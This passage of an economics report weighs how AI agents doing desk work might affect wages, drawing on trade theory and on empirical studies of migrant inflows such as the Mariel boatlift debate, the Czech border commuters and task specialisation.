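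They also argue that a model with many goods explains why large inflows of migrants had such small effects on wages, which had puzzled labour economists. The later studies weaken this argument. They confirm that wages often changed little, but attribute most of the adjustment to changes in firms' recipes, which should stay the same under the theorem. Small wage effects are therefore not evidence that industries shifted. There is better support for the more modest claim that a one-good model will overstate the fall in wages if part of an inflow goes into expanding industries, even when the shift is far from complete.

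For AI agents, the theorem is most useful as a list of conditions. World prices must stay fixed, the expanding industries must be able to sell abroad, the country must make at least as many traded goods as it has factors, and the inflow must be small enough for the shrinking industries to survive.

### World prices when every country gains AI agents

Migration moves workers from one country to another, so a small country can receive many of them without much effect on the world's output of any good. AI agents can become available in most countries within months of each other. If those countries all make more of the goods that need desk work, the price of those goods has to fall for customers to buy the extra output.

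The last row of the table shows a possible outcome. Suppose that agents anywhere in the world can do an hour of desk work for $3, as well as people do, and that good A still sells for $10. Manual workers then earn $3.50, and competition brings the price of B down to $9.50. Human desk workers earn $3, a quarter less than before. Desk wages would fall just as far in a small country that banned AI agents but kept making and trading both goods, because its firms would also have to sell B at $9.50, and at that price they could pay desk workers only $3.

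If desk hours rose by 25 percent in every country, and customers went on spending the same share of their money on each good, the price of B would have to fall to $5.50 when A sold for $10. The desk wage would fall from $4 to 33 cents. This example exaggerates the drop because it fixes the amount of work each unit takes, whereas real firms would use more desk work per unit as it became cheaper. If only one small country had the same 25 percent increase, its desk wage would not change.

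*What will AI do to global inequality*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to a rich North with many skilled workers and a poorer South with few. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for skilled labour and that its supply grows without limit. The skilled wage falls in both regions until skilled workers earn no more than unskilled ones. Average wages in the two regions therefore converge, but if most owners of AI live in the North, their income from it more than offsets this. The post describes the model as "especially wrong" in several respects. The model attributes the whole income gap between countries to differences in skills, which the post estimates explain about half of it, and it leaves out growth. If AI complements skilled workers instead, the effect on wages would be reversed.

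A worldwide fall in prices would also be hard for researchers to detect. Hanson and Slaughter point out that wages change equally in regions that sell the same goods at the same prices, so a shock to one region can spread to the others. In an extreme case of the gap between partial and total effects, a researcher who compares a region with many AI agents to one with few might find no difference in pay because pay had fallen equally in both.

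### Services that stay at home

When immigrants arrive in one region, its industries can expand without cutting prices much only if they have customers elsewhere. Burstein, Hanson and colleagues (2019), in *Tradability and the Labor-Market Impact of Immigration*, compare textile production with housekeeping, both of which employ many immigrants. A textile factory that gains workers can sell more cloth to other regions with only a small price cut, but a housekeeping business must cut its prices more to attract extra customers nearby.

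In their model, the effect on natives in jobs that employ many immigrants depends on how readily employers swap one group for the other and how much the output of those jobs expands when its price falls. If the first response is stronger, immigrants push natives out of those jobs. If the second is stronger, the jobs grow enough to draw natives in, which is more likely in traded work because its customers are not limited to one region.

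Burstein and his co-authors tested the idea with data from 1980 to 2012 on American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. Among non-traded occupations, an inflow of immigrants moved natives out of the jobs with the most immigrants and into others. Among traded occupations it had no such effect. Total pay in the occupations with many immigrants also rose more when the work was traded, as one would expect if those occupations had expanded their output. These effects are relative, so a housekeeper who did worse than a firefighter may still have gained overall.

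Much of what AI agents produce, such as software, translations or financial analysis, can cross a border at almost no cost. The people who do this work therefore seem to be in the position of textile workers, with a world market to absorb the extra output, but only as long as other places don't receive the same inflow. Burstein and colleagues used their model to simulate a doubling of high-skilled immigration, which would affect American regions more evenly than Latin American immigration does. In the simulation, traded occupations adjusted much more like non-traded ones, because every region was trying to sell more of the same services. Export markets might give desk workers some protection in a country that adopted agents early, but this protection would fade as other countries caught up.

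Other desk work serves only local customers. A school's administrators or a lawyer who specialises in national law cannot easily export more of what they do. The main model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) has two non-traded sectors in a country that buys AI from abroad. In the model, firms that adopt AI cut their costs and dismiss some workers, who look for jobs elsewhere and push down wages for their type of work. No export industry is available to hire them at the old wage, and the fees for the AI leave the country.

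### Whether AI adds another factor

World prices can fix only as many wages as there are traded goods. This limit applies only to factors that a country cannot buy abroad at a given price, so Gaston and Nelson's condition is that there are at least as many traded goods as non-traded factors. An AI agent that does desk work exactly as a person does adds no new factor, because the firm is still buying desk hours. An agent with a different mix of abilities seems to add one, like Ethier's migrants, but it does not count toward the limit if firms in a small country rent it at a world price. The price of that input is already given, so the zero-profit conditions can still fix the wages of the country's people.

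Wages then depend on the price of AI, and the number of agents has no separate effect. The calculation for Ethier's migrants still applies with specialised AI work in their place in industry B. When the world price of that AI work falls, desk workers gain and manual workers lose. Cheaper AI benefits the workers that the industry with the larger cost saving relies on most.

That can change as AI gets cheaper, because firms reorganise and an industry that once relied on skilled workers may come to rely on unskilled ones. In a version of *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that starts from two traded goods, such reversals can produce a "double harm" for unskilled workers. A large fall in the price of AI lowers their real wage. If the AI supplier then uses its market power to raise the price part of the way back, their real wage falls again. Unskilled workers are therefore worse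 off at an intermediate price than at a high or very low one.

Several recent models lie between these cases. In *Tariffs, taxes and wages in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the country makes three final goods and produces its own AI from skilled labour and capital, so AI adds no new factor of production, though it still competes with skilled workers for tasks. The Latin American model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues has a single traded sector, which combines capital, formal workers and imported AI. The world price of that sector's output and a given price for AI are not enough to determine both the return on capital and the formal wage, so the wage can vary with the amounts of capital and labour, as in a one-sector economy.

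Gaston and Nelson's point that goods far outnumber factors also depends on the time period. Over twenty years, "skilled labour" may be a single factor, because young people choose their training according to what pays. But a tax accountant cannot become a nurse in two years, so over that period each occupation is nearly a factor of its own. Gaston and Nelson accept that their argument fails over short periods and that adjustment can be slow and costly. AI agents' abilities can change with each release, so some workers might have to change occupations again before they finish retraining.

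### How many agents before an industry closes

In the example, desk hours could double before wages changed. Few countries have ever received migrants on that scale, but one AI agent for every desk worker would be enough. The limit is also easier to reach with agents because firms can keep renting more of them for as long as it is profitable, while the number of migrants depends largely on border controls and conditions in their home countries.

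Suppose one small country gains access to agents that do desk work for $3 an hour, while B still sells abroad for $11. At the old manual wage of $3, a unit of B now costs $9 to make. Firms make more of it and compete for manual workers until the manual wage reaches $5. At that wage a unit of A would cost $13 to make and sell for $10, so industry A closes. The country makes 120 units of B, which take 240 desk hours. Human desk workers now earn $3, a quarter less than before, and manual workers earn two thirds more, even though world prices have not changed.

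If the agents had cost more than $4 an hour, nobody would have hired them. Factor price insensitivity therefore applies to cheap agents only when something limits their number, such as a shortage of the computing capacity (compute) needed to run them. If there were only enough compute for 30 hours of desk work, firms would bid the rental price of an agent up to $4 an hour, the wage a person earns for that work. Wages would stay at $3 and $4, and the owners of the compute would keep the difference between $4 and the hourly cost of running an agent.

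A wider range of products can soften the effect of a large inflow. Suppose the country could also make good C, which takes 1 manual hour and 5 desk hours and sells for $17. At the original wages C costs $23 to make, so nobody makes it. Once desk hours pass 240, firms make it alongside B, and the zero-profit conditions for those two goods give a desk wage of $2 and a manual wage of $7. Those wages hold until desk hours reach 600. The desk wage therefore falls in steps, and between steps it doesn't respond to further inflow, instead of collapsing at once.

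There is some evidence that variety matters in this way. Jeanne Lafortune, José Tessada and Carolina González-Velosa studied American farming between 1910 and 1940, when low-skilled immigrants were arriving. According to Dustmann and Schönberg's summary, farmers changed their mix of crops in response, but only in regions that already grew a variety.

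## What the studies of migrant workers measured and found

The one-sector model usually predicts that an inflow of migrants lowers the pay of the workers most like them, while in the trade model that pay may not change. Economists have tested these predictions by comparing workers who faced many migrants with workers who faced few. The comparison they choose determines whether they measure a total or a partial effect.

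### What each comparison measures

The simplest design compares regions. A researcher records how much natives' pay changed in each region and relates it to the number of newcomers who found work there, as a percentage of the natives already employed:

Change in pay = change common to all regions + θ · inflow + other local influences

Here θ is the total effect of a 1 percent inflow on pay in the region. The researcher can also estimate this effect separately for low-skilled and high-skilled natives while still counting all the newcomers. The result for low-skilled natives includes what they lose to direct competitors and what they gain from other newcomers and new investment.

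A second design compares skill groups within regions. In a town that received newcomers, the researcher subtracts the change in waiters' pay from the change in cooks' pay, then subtracts the same difference for a town that received none. This cancels out anything that affected a whole town, such as a tourist boom that raised everyone's pay and also attracted migrants. It also cancels out any effect the newcomers had on the whole town, so it measures only a partial effect.

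Borjas introduced a third design in 2003. He argued that comparing regions misses much of the effect, because workers who leave a region with many newcomers, or decide not to move there, spread it across the country. He therefore divided the national workforce by education and years of experience. This design shows, for example, whether high-school dropouts with ten years' experience did worse than those with thirty. It leaves out any effect common to all workers or to all dropouts, so its partial effect is narrower than that of the second design.

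The table uses the earlier example of low-skilled newcomers equal in number to 10 percent of low-skilled natives, with a σ of 2. The last row adds a rise in productivity caused by the newcomers, which the basic model leaves out.

| What happens besides the inflow | Low-skilled pay | High-skilled pay | Average pay | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stays fixed | −4.3% | +0.7% | −1.3% | −5 points |
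| Capital grows in step with labour | −3% | +2% | 0% | −5 points |
| Capital grows, and higher productivity adds 4% to everyone's pay | +1% | +6% | +4% | −5 points |

Comparing skill groups gives the same negative result in every row, even though everyone gains in the last one. Only comparing regions could distinguish the three cases.

All three designs can understate any harm to pay from the inflow if migrants choose places or occupations where pay is already rising. Researchers usually address this by predicting the inflow from where earlier migrants settled. If a tenth of a country's Polish immigrants lived in one region years ago, researchers assign a tenth of the new Polish arrivals to that region and use this prediction in place of the actual number. The method works if the earlier settlement pattern is unrelated to recent local changes in pay, which is more plausible when the pattern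 is old and local booms are short. It can also work if the sizes of the inflows from many different countries are effectively random. Dustmann and Schönberg doubt that this second condition often holds, because one or two nationalities, such as Mexicans in the United States, may dominate the inflow.

### The Mariel boatlift

On 20 April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 sailed to Florida within months, and many settled in Miami because other Cubans lived there. Miami's job market therefore had little influence on when they came or where they settled.

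Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, estimated that the boatlift raised Miami's labour force by 7 percent. He compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg and found that the boatlift had virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cuban workers. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) repeats the calculation for unemployment, which fell by 1.1 percentage points in Miami relative to the other cities, with a standard error of 1.5. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of nearly 2.

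Cuban workers' unemployment rate did rise, by about 3 percentage points. From this increase, *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023) calculates that every 100 arrivals pushed 15 local Cubans out of work. This assumes that the extra unemployment fell on Cubans who already lived in Miami. But new arrivals without jobs would also have raised the Cuban rate, and Card concluded that the boatlift did not substantially affect earlier Cuban immigrants.

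Card's result was the standard account for 25 years. In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), Borjas objected that Card had not looked closely enough at the workers most like the newcomers. About 60 percent of the Mariel Cubans had not finished high school. By his count, they increased Miami's labour force by 8 percent, the number of high-school dropouts by 18 percent, and the number of college graduates by 3 percent. He found that the pay of dropouts in Miami fell by 10 to 30 percent relative to other cities, reached its lowest point around 1985 and recovered by 1990. He found no unusual fall in the pay of workers who had finished high school.

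Borjas also criticised Card for choosing comparison cities partly because their employment grew at a similar rate to Miami's between 1976 and 1984, a period that includes the years after the boatlift. If the boatlift damaged Miami's job market, this rule would tend to select cities that something else had damaged. Between 1979 and 1985, dropouts' pay in Miami fell by 35 percent relative to the cities Borjas preferred and by 22 percent relative to Card's, so the choice of cities explains only part of the disagreement.

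Estimates of how the 1980 Mariel boatlift affected wages in Miami depend heavily on the choice of workers and survey. Borjas studied non-Hispanic male high school dropouts aged 25 to 59, mainly in the March edition of the Current Population Survey. Before 1990, an average March survey included fewer than 20 of these men in Miami. In *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, Peri and Yasenov (2017) estimate that in samples this small, measurement error alone can produce differences of 15 or even 20 percent in average pay. They preferred a larger version of the survey, which asks about current weekly pay, and included women, younger workers and non-Cuban Hispanics. They then used the synthetic control method to compare Miami with a mix of 43 other cities, weighted to resemble Miami before the boatlift. They found no significant change in dropouts' wages or unemployment.

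Borjas had criticised a 2015 draft of Peri and Yasenov's study for its broader sample. The draft included teenagers aged 16 to 18, most of them still at school, whom the survey counts as dropouts. The 2017 version leaves them out but keeps another group he objected to, non-Cuban Hispanics, many of whom had immigrated after 1980. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt noticed that in Borjas's narrower sample of Miami dropouts, the share of Black men rose sharply around the time of the boatlift. Because Black men earned less on average, this would have lowered measured pay even if nobody's wage had changed. *Correlated Synthetic Controls* (2025) treats this shift as perhaps the most fundamental problem with the Miami data, versions of which Card, Borjas, and Peri and Yasenov all used.

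Borjas (2017), in *Still More on Mariel*, answered that the Black share of dropouts rose too early to explain the fall in pay. In the March survey, it jumped from 36 to 63 percent between 1978 and 1979, before the boatlift, and then stayed about the same while pay fell. He also adjusted the wages for race. After this adjustment, dropouts' pay in Miami in 1984–86 was about 22 percent lower than before the boatlift, relative to all other cities, compared with about 33 percent in his original estimate. In the larger survey, the adjusted fall was only about 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. He then compared Miami with all 123,410 possible sets of four cities. The median fall over 1981–86 was 18 percent in the March survey and 5 percent in the larger one.

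The one-sector model gives a rough idea of which figures are plausible. If the two skill groups are dropouts and everyone else, and σ is 2, an inflow of this size should lower dropouts' pay by about 8 percent before capital adjusts and about 5 percent afterwards. The estimate from the larger survey is within this range, and a finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a fall of that size. A fall of 20 or 30 percent would require dropouts and other workers to be much poorer substitutes than most studies suggest. The boatlift is therefore weak evidence that an inflow has no effect on the workers who compete most closely with the new arrivals, and even weaker evidence that the effect is very large.

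Chance events in a single city can also resemble the effect of an inflow, as Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger showed in 1999. They studied a second boatlift, in 1994, which American authorities had diverted to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Using Card's method, they found that it had apparently harmed Black workers in Miami, although the Cubans seemed never to have arrived there. Borjas later found in the 2000 census that many of them had eventually reached the United States, so the test was weaker than it had seemed. Peri and Yasenov repeated it with a synthetic control and found no significant change. Even so, Card's original standard errors did not allow for such chance events.

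### Jobs that natives did not take

After the fall of the Iron Curtain, Germany let Czech workers commute to jobs in the border region. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2017) found that an inflow equal to 1 percent of local employment lowered natives' pay by only 0.13 percent but their employment by 0.93 percent. For every 100 Czechs who started work, about 93 fewer natives had jobs in the area, so measuring wages alone would have missed most of the effect.

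Regional figures like these do not show whether anyone lost a job. A later study by Dustmann, Schönberg, Stuhler and Sebastian Otten used records that follow individual workers, and divided the fall in native employment into three groups: people who lost their jobs and stopped working, people who moved to jobs in other regions, and people who would otherwise have started work in the region but did not. The third group accounted for most of the fall. Job losses among natives who were already employed were small and statistically significant in only one year. The regional figure probably also exaggerates the harm, because some natives not hired by local firms may have had jobs elsewhere.

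In the same records, the regional average of natives' pay barely changed. But among natives who worked in the region both before and after the inflow, a 1-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of employment lowered pay by 0.19 percent after three years and 0.24 percent after five. The regional average did not reflect this loss because employment fell more among low-paid natives. When such workers leave, or employers do not hire them, average pay rises even if no individual gets a raise. Dustmann and Schönberg cite three other studies in which the estimated loss grew once researchers followed the same people over time.

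### Gains and losses along the wage scale

Between 1997 and 2005, the foreign-born share of Britain's population rose by 3 percentage points. Dustmann, Tommaso Frattini and Ian Preston (2013) ranked workers by pay and found that recent immigrants were heavily overrepresented in the lowest-paid fifth, underrepresented from there up to the 90th percentile, and overrepresented again at the top.

Natives' wages showed roughly the reverse pattern. Immigration lowered pay near the bottom of the wage scale and raised it further up, with smaller effects at the top. The average effect was positive but imprecisely estimated. Because the study compared regions, it measured total effects, so workers in the middle gained outright, not only relative to others. The differences in effects along the scale imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6 between workers at different wage levels. This would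 make them poor substitutes, so an inflow at one level would change relative pay a lot.

Mette Foged and Giovanni Peri (2016) followed individual workers in Denmark and found that a mostly low-skilled inflow of migrants raised both the wages and the employment of less skilled natives. They attributed this to natives moving into more skilled work, which the basic model leaves out.

Switzerland had a similar result for skilled workers. When it gave workers from neighbouring countries freer access to jobs near the border, most of the newcomers were highly skilled, and the wages and employment of highly skilled natives rose. Andreas Beerli and his co-authors (2021) attributed the gain to greater innovation. Skilled natives also gained relative to less skilled ones, so even the partial effect went against the model's prediction.

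Four studies summarised by Dustmann and Schönberg, including the British one, found that pay fell in the skill group that received the most newcomers. The Danish and Swiss results show that other responses can be strong enough to reverse this loss, but they don't show that close competitors usually gain.

### National groups by schooling and experience

Borjas's 2003 study sorted American men into 32 groups, using four levels of education and eight of experience. When the immigrant share of employment in a group rose by 1 percentage point, natives in that group earned 0.57 percent less per week and spent 0.52 percent less of their time in work, relative to other groups with the same schooling. Later studies with this design also tend to find losses, and to find larger ones than studies that compare skill groups within regions.

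Borjas's explanation is that workers move between regions more easily than they leave the national workforce, so part of the effect spreads beyond the region that receives the migrants. He also found that regional estimates were more negative for larger regions. But the designs compare different groups. The differences between dropouts with ten years' experience and those with thirty are not the same as the differences between dropouts and graduates, and firms may adapt more easily to one kind of change than to the other.

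The estimates also depend on how researchers measure the inflow of immigrants. The immigrant share of employment rises when immigrants arrive and also when natives leave their jobs for unrelated reasons. In a group with 90 natives and 10 immigrants, the share rises from 10 to 11 percent if 9 natives stop working. If a slump in that group's industries caused both the job losses and a fall in pay, immigration will appear to have lowered wages. Card and Peri (2016) instead divided the number of new immigrants by the group's earlier employment and compared changes over time. Their estimates were smaller than Borjas's and not statistically significant.

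### Whether natives and immigrants with the same schooling are perfect substitutes

Some economists instead estimate the elasticities in a full model and use it to calculate total effects. In the same 2003 study, Borjas used this method to calculate that immigration to the United States between 1980 and 2000 lowered natives' wages by 3.2 percent on average. He calculated a loss of 13.6 percent for dropouts with 16 to 20 years' experience and a gain of 0.8 percent for workers with some college education and 36 to 40 years' experience.

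Gianmarco Ottaviano and Peri (2012) used a similar model for 1990 to 2006 and calculated small gains for natives and a loss of 6.8 percent for immigrants already in the country. They made different assumptions about capital than Borjas did, and they treated natives and immigrants with the same schooling and experience as imperfect substitutes, while Borjas treated them as perfect substitutes.

The studies estimated how easily immigrants and natives substitute for each other from how far immigrants' pay fell relative to natives' as immigrants became more numerous. For the United States, this method gave the elasticity of about 19 mentioned earlier. The figure of about 7 comes from a study of Britain by Marco Manacorda, Alan Manning and Jonathan Wadsworth (2012), which also found that immigration reduced the pay of earlier immigrants much more than that of natives. Borjas, Jeffrey Grogger and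 Gordon Hanson disputed the American result and argued that the data do not rule out perfect substitution.

This elasticity, σ, affects immigrants' pay much more than natives' pay. Suppose immigrants earn a tenth of a skill group's total pay, their number rises by 10 percent, and the group's average pay does not change. With a σ of 19, the pay of immigrants already in the group falls by about 0.5 percent and natives' pay rises by 0.05 percent. With a σ of 7, immigrants' pay falls by 1.3 percent and natives' pay rises by 0.14 percent. If immigrants and natives are perfect substitutes, neither group's pay changes.

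Imperfect substitution therefore adds little to natives' pay. Borjas calculated a 3.2 percent loss with capital held fixed, while Ottaviano and Peri calculated small gains with capital that adjusts fully, and this difference in assumptions accounts for most of the gap between their results.

Researchers also disagree about whether high-school dropouts and high-school graduates are perfect substitutes. If they are, they belong in one group, which the Mariel boatlift increased by only 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for dropouts alone. A smaller increase would have had less effect on pay. Card and Lewis found the two groups were close to perfect substitutes over ten-year periods. Borjas disagrees because in Miami only dropouts' pay fell sharply, but that argument relies on the small samples described above.

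### When a diploma misstates the competition

An engineer who emigrates may drive a taxi for the first few years because employers don't recognise a foreign degree or the engineer doesn't yet speak the language well. Economists call this downgrading. Dustmann, Frattini and Preston measured it in Britain by predicting what recent immigrants would earn if employers rewarded their education and experience as they do natives'. The predictions implied that these immigrants would be underrepresented below the 60th percentile of the wage scale, but they were overrepresented there. Researchers have also found downgrading in Germany and the United States.

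Downgrading can make an inflow appear to help the workers it is assumed to compete with. Suppose a thousand foreign graduates arrive in a city and all take low-skilled jobs, which lowers the pay of low-skilled natives. A researcher who groups workers by education will record an inflow of graduates and see that native graduates did better than other natives. The researcher may then conclude that newcomers raise the relative pay of the group they join.

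When foreign graduates do low-skilled work, this also affects estimates of the elasticity of substitution between natives and immigrants. These graduates earn low-skilled wages, so their pay falls when more of them arrive, while the pay of native graduates doesn't. In the data, this looks like imperfect substitution between foreign and native graduates, even though the foreign graduates may be perfect substitutes for low-skilled natives. Dustmann and Preston (2012) showed that estimates such as those for the United States and Britain may therefore understate how closely immigrants compete with natives who do the same work.

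To avoid this mistake, researchers can group workers by occupation or, as in the British study, by their place on the wage scale. Researchers who study AI agents could make a similar mistake if they used the professional exams an agent can pass to infer which workers it competes with, since employers may give it quite different work.

### Visa lotteries among firms

The United States limits the number of H-1B visas, which let firms hire skilled foreign workers, especially in science and engineering. When firms apply for more visas than are available, a lottery decides who gets them. Researchers can compare firms that win with firms that lose, since the two groups differ only by chance. The H-2B programme for low-skilled workers allows similar comparisons.

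The results for H-1B visas conflict. Parag Mahajan and his co-authors (2024) found that winning a visa had little effect on how many natives a firm employed. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) used a similar design and found significant declines. Two studies of the H-2B programme found that firms with more foreign workers produced more while employing about as many natives as before.

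Even a perfect visa lottery allows only a narrow comparison, between firms that won and firms that lost. In a competitive labour market, one firm's extra workers do not change the going wage, so the comparison cannot reveal a wage effect. It also misses effects on other firms. If a landscaping company wins visas and takes contracts from a rival that lost, it may keep all its native staff while the rival dismisses some of its own. The lottery would show no harm to natives at the winning firm, even though fewer natives had jobs in the city. The same limitation applies when comparing firms that adopt AI agents with firms that do not, and there is usually no lottery to make the two groups alike.

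### Why the estimates differ

Dustmann and Schönberg report a wide range of estimates of total effects from comparisons of regions. The most negative estimates imply that a 1-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the labour force lowers natives' pay by 0.8 to 0.95 percent. One of these comes from Jennifer Hunt's 1992 study of the 900,000 people who moved to France after Algeria's independence. Other estimates are close to zero, and two British estimates are positive but imprecise.

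The largest wage losses exceed the 0.3 percent "worst case" from the one-sector model, but they could be correct if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is well below 1. If capital receives one third of income, a wage loss of 0.8 to 1 percent for each 1 percent of added labour implies an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which is at or below the bottom of the range that Yango cites.

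For the Czech commuters, the implied loss is 1.8 percent, but this figure is sensitive to small changes in the employment estimate. Native employment fell almost as much as Czech employment rose, so total employment grew by only 0.07 percent for each 1 percent inflow, and the calculation divides the fall in wages by that small number. If native employment had fallen by 0.87 percent instead of 0.93 percent, the implied loss would be about 1 percent.

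The length of time each study covers may explain part of the variation. Joan Monras (2020) studied Mexicans who came to the United States after the peso crisis and measured relative wages one year later. His estimate is the most negative among the comparisons of skill groups that Dustmann and Schönberg list, and the only one that implies a σ below 2. Card and Lewis's comparison covered ten years, which gave firms time to invest and change how they work. These studies also differ in the groups they compare and in how much downgrading affects the data, so time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

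The evidence fits the one-sector model's prediction that the workers who compete most closely with immigrants usually lose relative to other workers. No single figure captures how immigration affects natives' pay, because the result depends on who arrives, how quickly capital and workers adjust, and whether the study measures a total or a partial effect. For example, the same inflow could greatly lower dropouts' pay relative to graduates' after one year and leave average pay unchanged after ten.

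## How workers move into tasks the newcomers do less well

Less skilled Danes gained from an inflow of low-skilled migrants, and Foged and Peri attributed the gain to natives moving into more skilled work. Such moves are probably the main reason that migrants can complement workers with the same schooling. A job consists of several tasks, and newcomers are rarely equally good at all of them. If they take over the tasks they do relatively well, existing workers can concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable as the newcomers produce more.

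### Manual work and communication

In *Task Specialization, Immigration, and Wages*, Peri and Sparber (2009) modelled this process for American workers with no education beyond high school. These workers' jobs combine manual tasks, which need strength, dexterity or coordination, with communication tasks such as training and directing people. They assume that migrants are about as good as natives at manual tasks but worse at communication, because many speak English imperfectly.

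Each worker spends a share of time l on manual tasks and the rest on communication, and earns:

Pay = l^δ · μ · w_M + (1 − l)^δ · ζ · w_C

Here μ and ζ are the worker's abilities at manual and communication tasks, and w_M and w_C are what employers pay for a unit of each. δ lies between 0 and 1, so extra time on one task adds less and less, and every worker does some of both. Every mix of tasks corresponds to an occupation, and workers change their mix by changing jobs. An assembler of electrical equipment supplies 0.16 units of communication for each unit of manual work, and a seller of financial services supplies 3.12.

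Workers choose the mix that pays them most, which gives:

Communication ÷ manual = (w_C / w_M)^(δ/(1−δ)) · (ζ / μ)^(1/(1−δ))

They do more communication when it pays relatively better or when they are relatively good at it.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and manual and communication tasks both pay $10 a unit. A native with an ability of 1 at each task splits their time equally between the two. A migrant who is half as good at communication spends 80 percent of their time on manual work. More migrants then arrive, and manual pay falls to $9. Crews with more labourers need more supervisors, so communication pay rises to $10.80. The native moves to a job that is 41 percent manual and loses 0.6 percent of their earnings, when they would have lost 1 percent by staying in the old job. Migrants who were already there lose 6.1 percent, even after changing jobs.

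In this example, the native worker is protected mostly because they already did a lot of communication work. Moving from manual to communication work matters more when many natives do it, because fewer of them then compete for manual work and its pay falls less.

Peri and Sparber tested the model on census data for US states from 1960 to 2000. They measured each occupation's tasks with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates the abilities a job requires. In states with larger inflows of less educated migrants, less educated natives moved further towards communication tasks. Work in those states still became more manual overall, because the newcomers did so much manual work, and pay for communication tasks rose relative to pay for manual ones. These results held when Peri and Sparber predicted the inflow from where Mexicans had lived in 1960, or from a state's distance to the Mexican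 border. The results may understate the shift, since the data don't capture natives who took on more communication without changing occupation.

In simulations based on these estimates, immigration had almost no effect on less educated natives' pay nationally. Their pay fell in states where the inflow was heavily less educated, though usually not by much, and it rose in some states. The national effect was probably small partly because many educated migrants arrived in the same period, which kept the two education groups in balance.

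The simulated wages imply an elasticity of substitution between natives and immigrants of 20 to 47, averaging 33, which is close to perfect substitution. With a σ of 33, the 10 percent rise in the number of immigrants in the earlier example would raise natives' pay by only 0.03 percent. Specialisation therefore explains why natives lost so little better than it explains why they might gain.

In the model, migrants are at a disadvantage only in language. A lack of local knowledge, such as which suppliers are reliable, could have the same effect, but the data do not measure it. AI agents have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since they write fluently but cannot do manual work. Less educated natives avoided competing with migrants by moving into jobs that use more language, but office workers facing AI agents may have to move into jobs that use less.

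### Comparative advantage when agents are better at everything

An agent may eventually do every desk task better than a person. In a May 2026 essay, the economics site Econlib argued that people would still have work, because the computing capacity that runs agents has other uses. The argument applies David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage. A master weaver who winds bobbins faster than the apprentice still leaves the winding to the apprentice, because winding would take time away from weaving.

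Suppose an agent can write 20 reports or carry out 4 client reviews in an hour of computing, while a person can do one of either in an hour. The agent is better at both, but each review it does uses computing that could have produced 5 reports, whereas a person who does a review gives up only one report. If computing costs $80 an hour, a review by the agent costs $20, so an employer will pay a person up to $20 for an hour spent doing one. If competition brings the price of a report down to its computing cost of $4, a $20 wage buys 5 reports, while the person could have written only one in that hour.

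| Situation | Agent's output per hour | Person's best task | Highest hourly wage | Reports that wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 reports or 4 reviews | Reviews | $20 | 5 |
| Agent improves at reports | 200 reports or 4 reviews | Reviews | $20 | 50 |
| Agent improves at reviews | 20 reports or 40 reviews | Reports | $4 | 1 |
| Computing falls to $8 an hour | 20 reports or 4 reviews | Reviews | $2 | 5 |

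The argument guarantees only that the person can buy at least as many reports or reviews as he or she could have produced alone, which holds in every row. Someone who earned $30 an hour before agents existed can buy less food and housing in all four rows, as agents have not made either cheaper. Comparative advantage does not guarantee a minimum wage, and Econlib accepts that pay may fall along with the cost of computing.

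The two middle rows show that the effect on people's wages depends on which task the agent gets better at. When it improves at reports, which people have already given up, their wage buys more. When it improves at reviews, people return to writing reports and their highest wage falls by four fifths, even though computing costs the same.

### How long the remaining tasks last

Migrants usually take years to learn a language well, and Peri and Sparber's data come from censuses ten years apart, so natives had time to change jobs. But an AI agent can improve at a task with its next release. In the test of professional tasks described earlier, a model from March 2026 matched or beat professionals most of the time.

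In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), the economist Jason Furman reports building a program that writes an economics paper from a brief instruction in two to ten hours. He thinks AI writes decent papers and very good briefings with almost no human input. He writes that complaints about AI inventing facts may have been fair a year or two earlier but are now barely relevant. Peri and Sparber count written expression as a communication ability.

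People can also work well alongside a machine for a time and then lose that role. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson note that in chess and Go, teams of a human and a computer briefly beat either playing alone, until better programs made the human unnecessary. They suggest that customer service may be following the same pattern.

Whether workers can keep up with such changes depends partly on the cost of switching occupations. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) modelled the careers of Americans whom a national survey has followed since 1979, and estimated that a switch costs a worker the equivalent of 29 percent of a year's pay. Given how heavily workers in the model discount the future, a worker who switches to a job paying 10 percent more would need about six years of the higher pay to recover that cost. If the new job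 paid 20 percent more, it would take just over two years. The calculation leaves out other reasons for moving, such as liking the new job better. Still, few workers in 2026 could be confident that agents would not be able to do a given desk task within six years.

Some tasks may stay with people even if agents become able to do them. When Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, he spent much of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and attending meetings. He doesn't think AI can do this work. Part of the reason may be that Congress wants to question a person who is accountable for the advice, and a better model would not change that. Licensing rules can have a similar effect. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist letting nurses with AI tools make diagnoses that are now reserved for doctors.

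### Expert tasks and simple tasks

Autor and Thompson argue that pay depends on which of a job's tasks a machine takes over. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could do. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with the harder problems. Their wages rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent, because fewer people could do the remaining work. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the difficult tracking and pricing, leaving mostly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their employment rose by 175 percent, because many more people qualified for the job.

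The same pattern appeared across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Autor and Thompson measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. This association may not be causal, because other changes in an occupation could have affected both its tasks and its pay.

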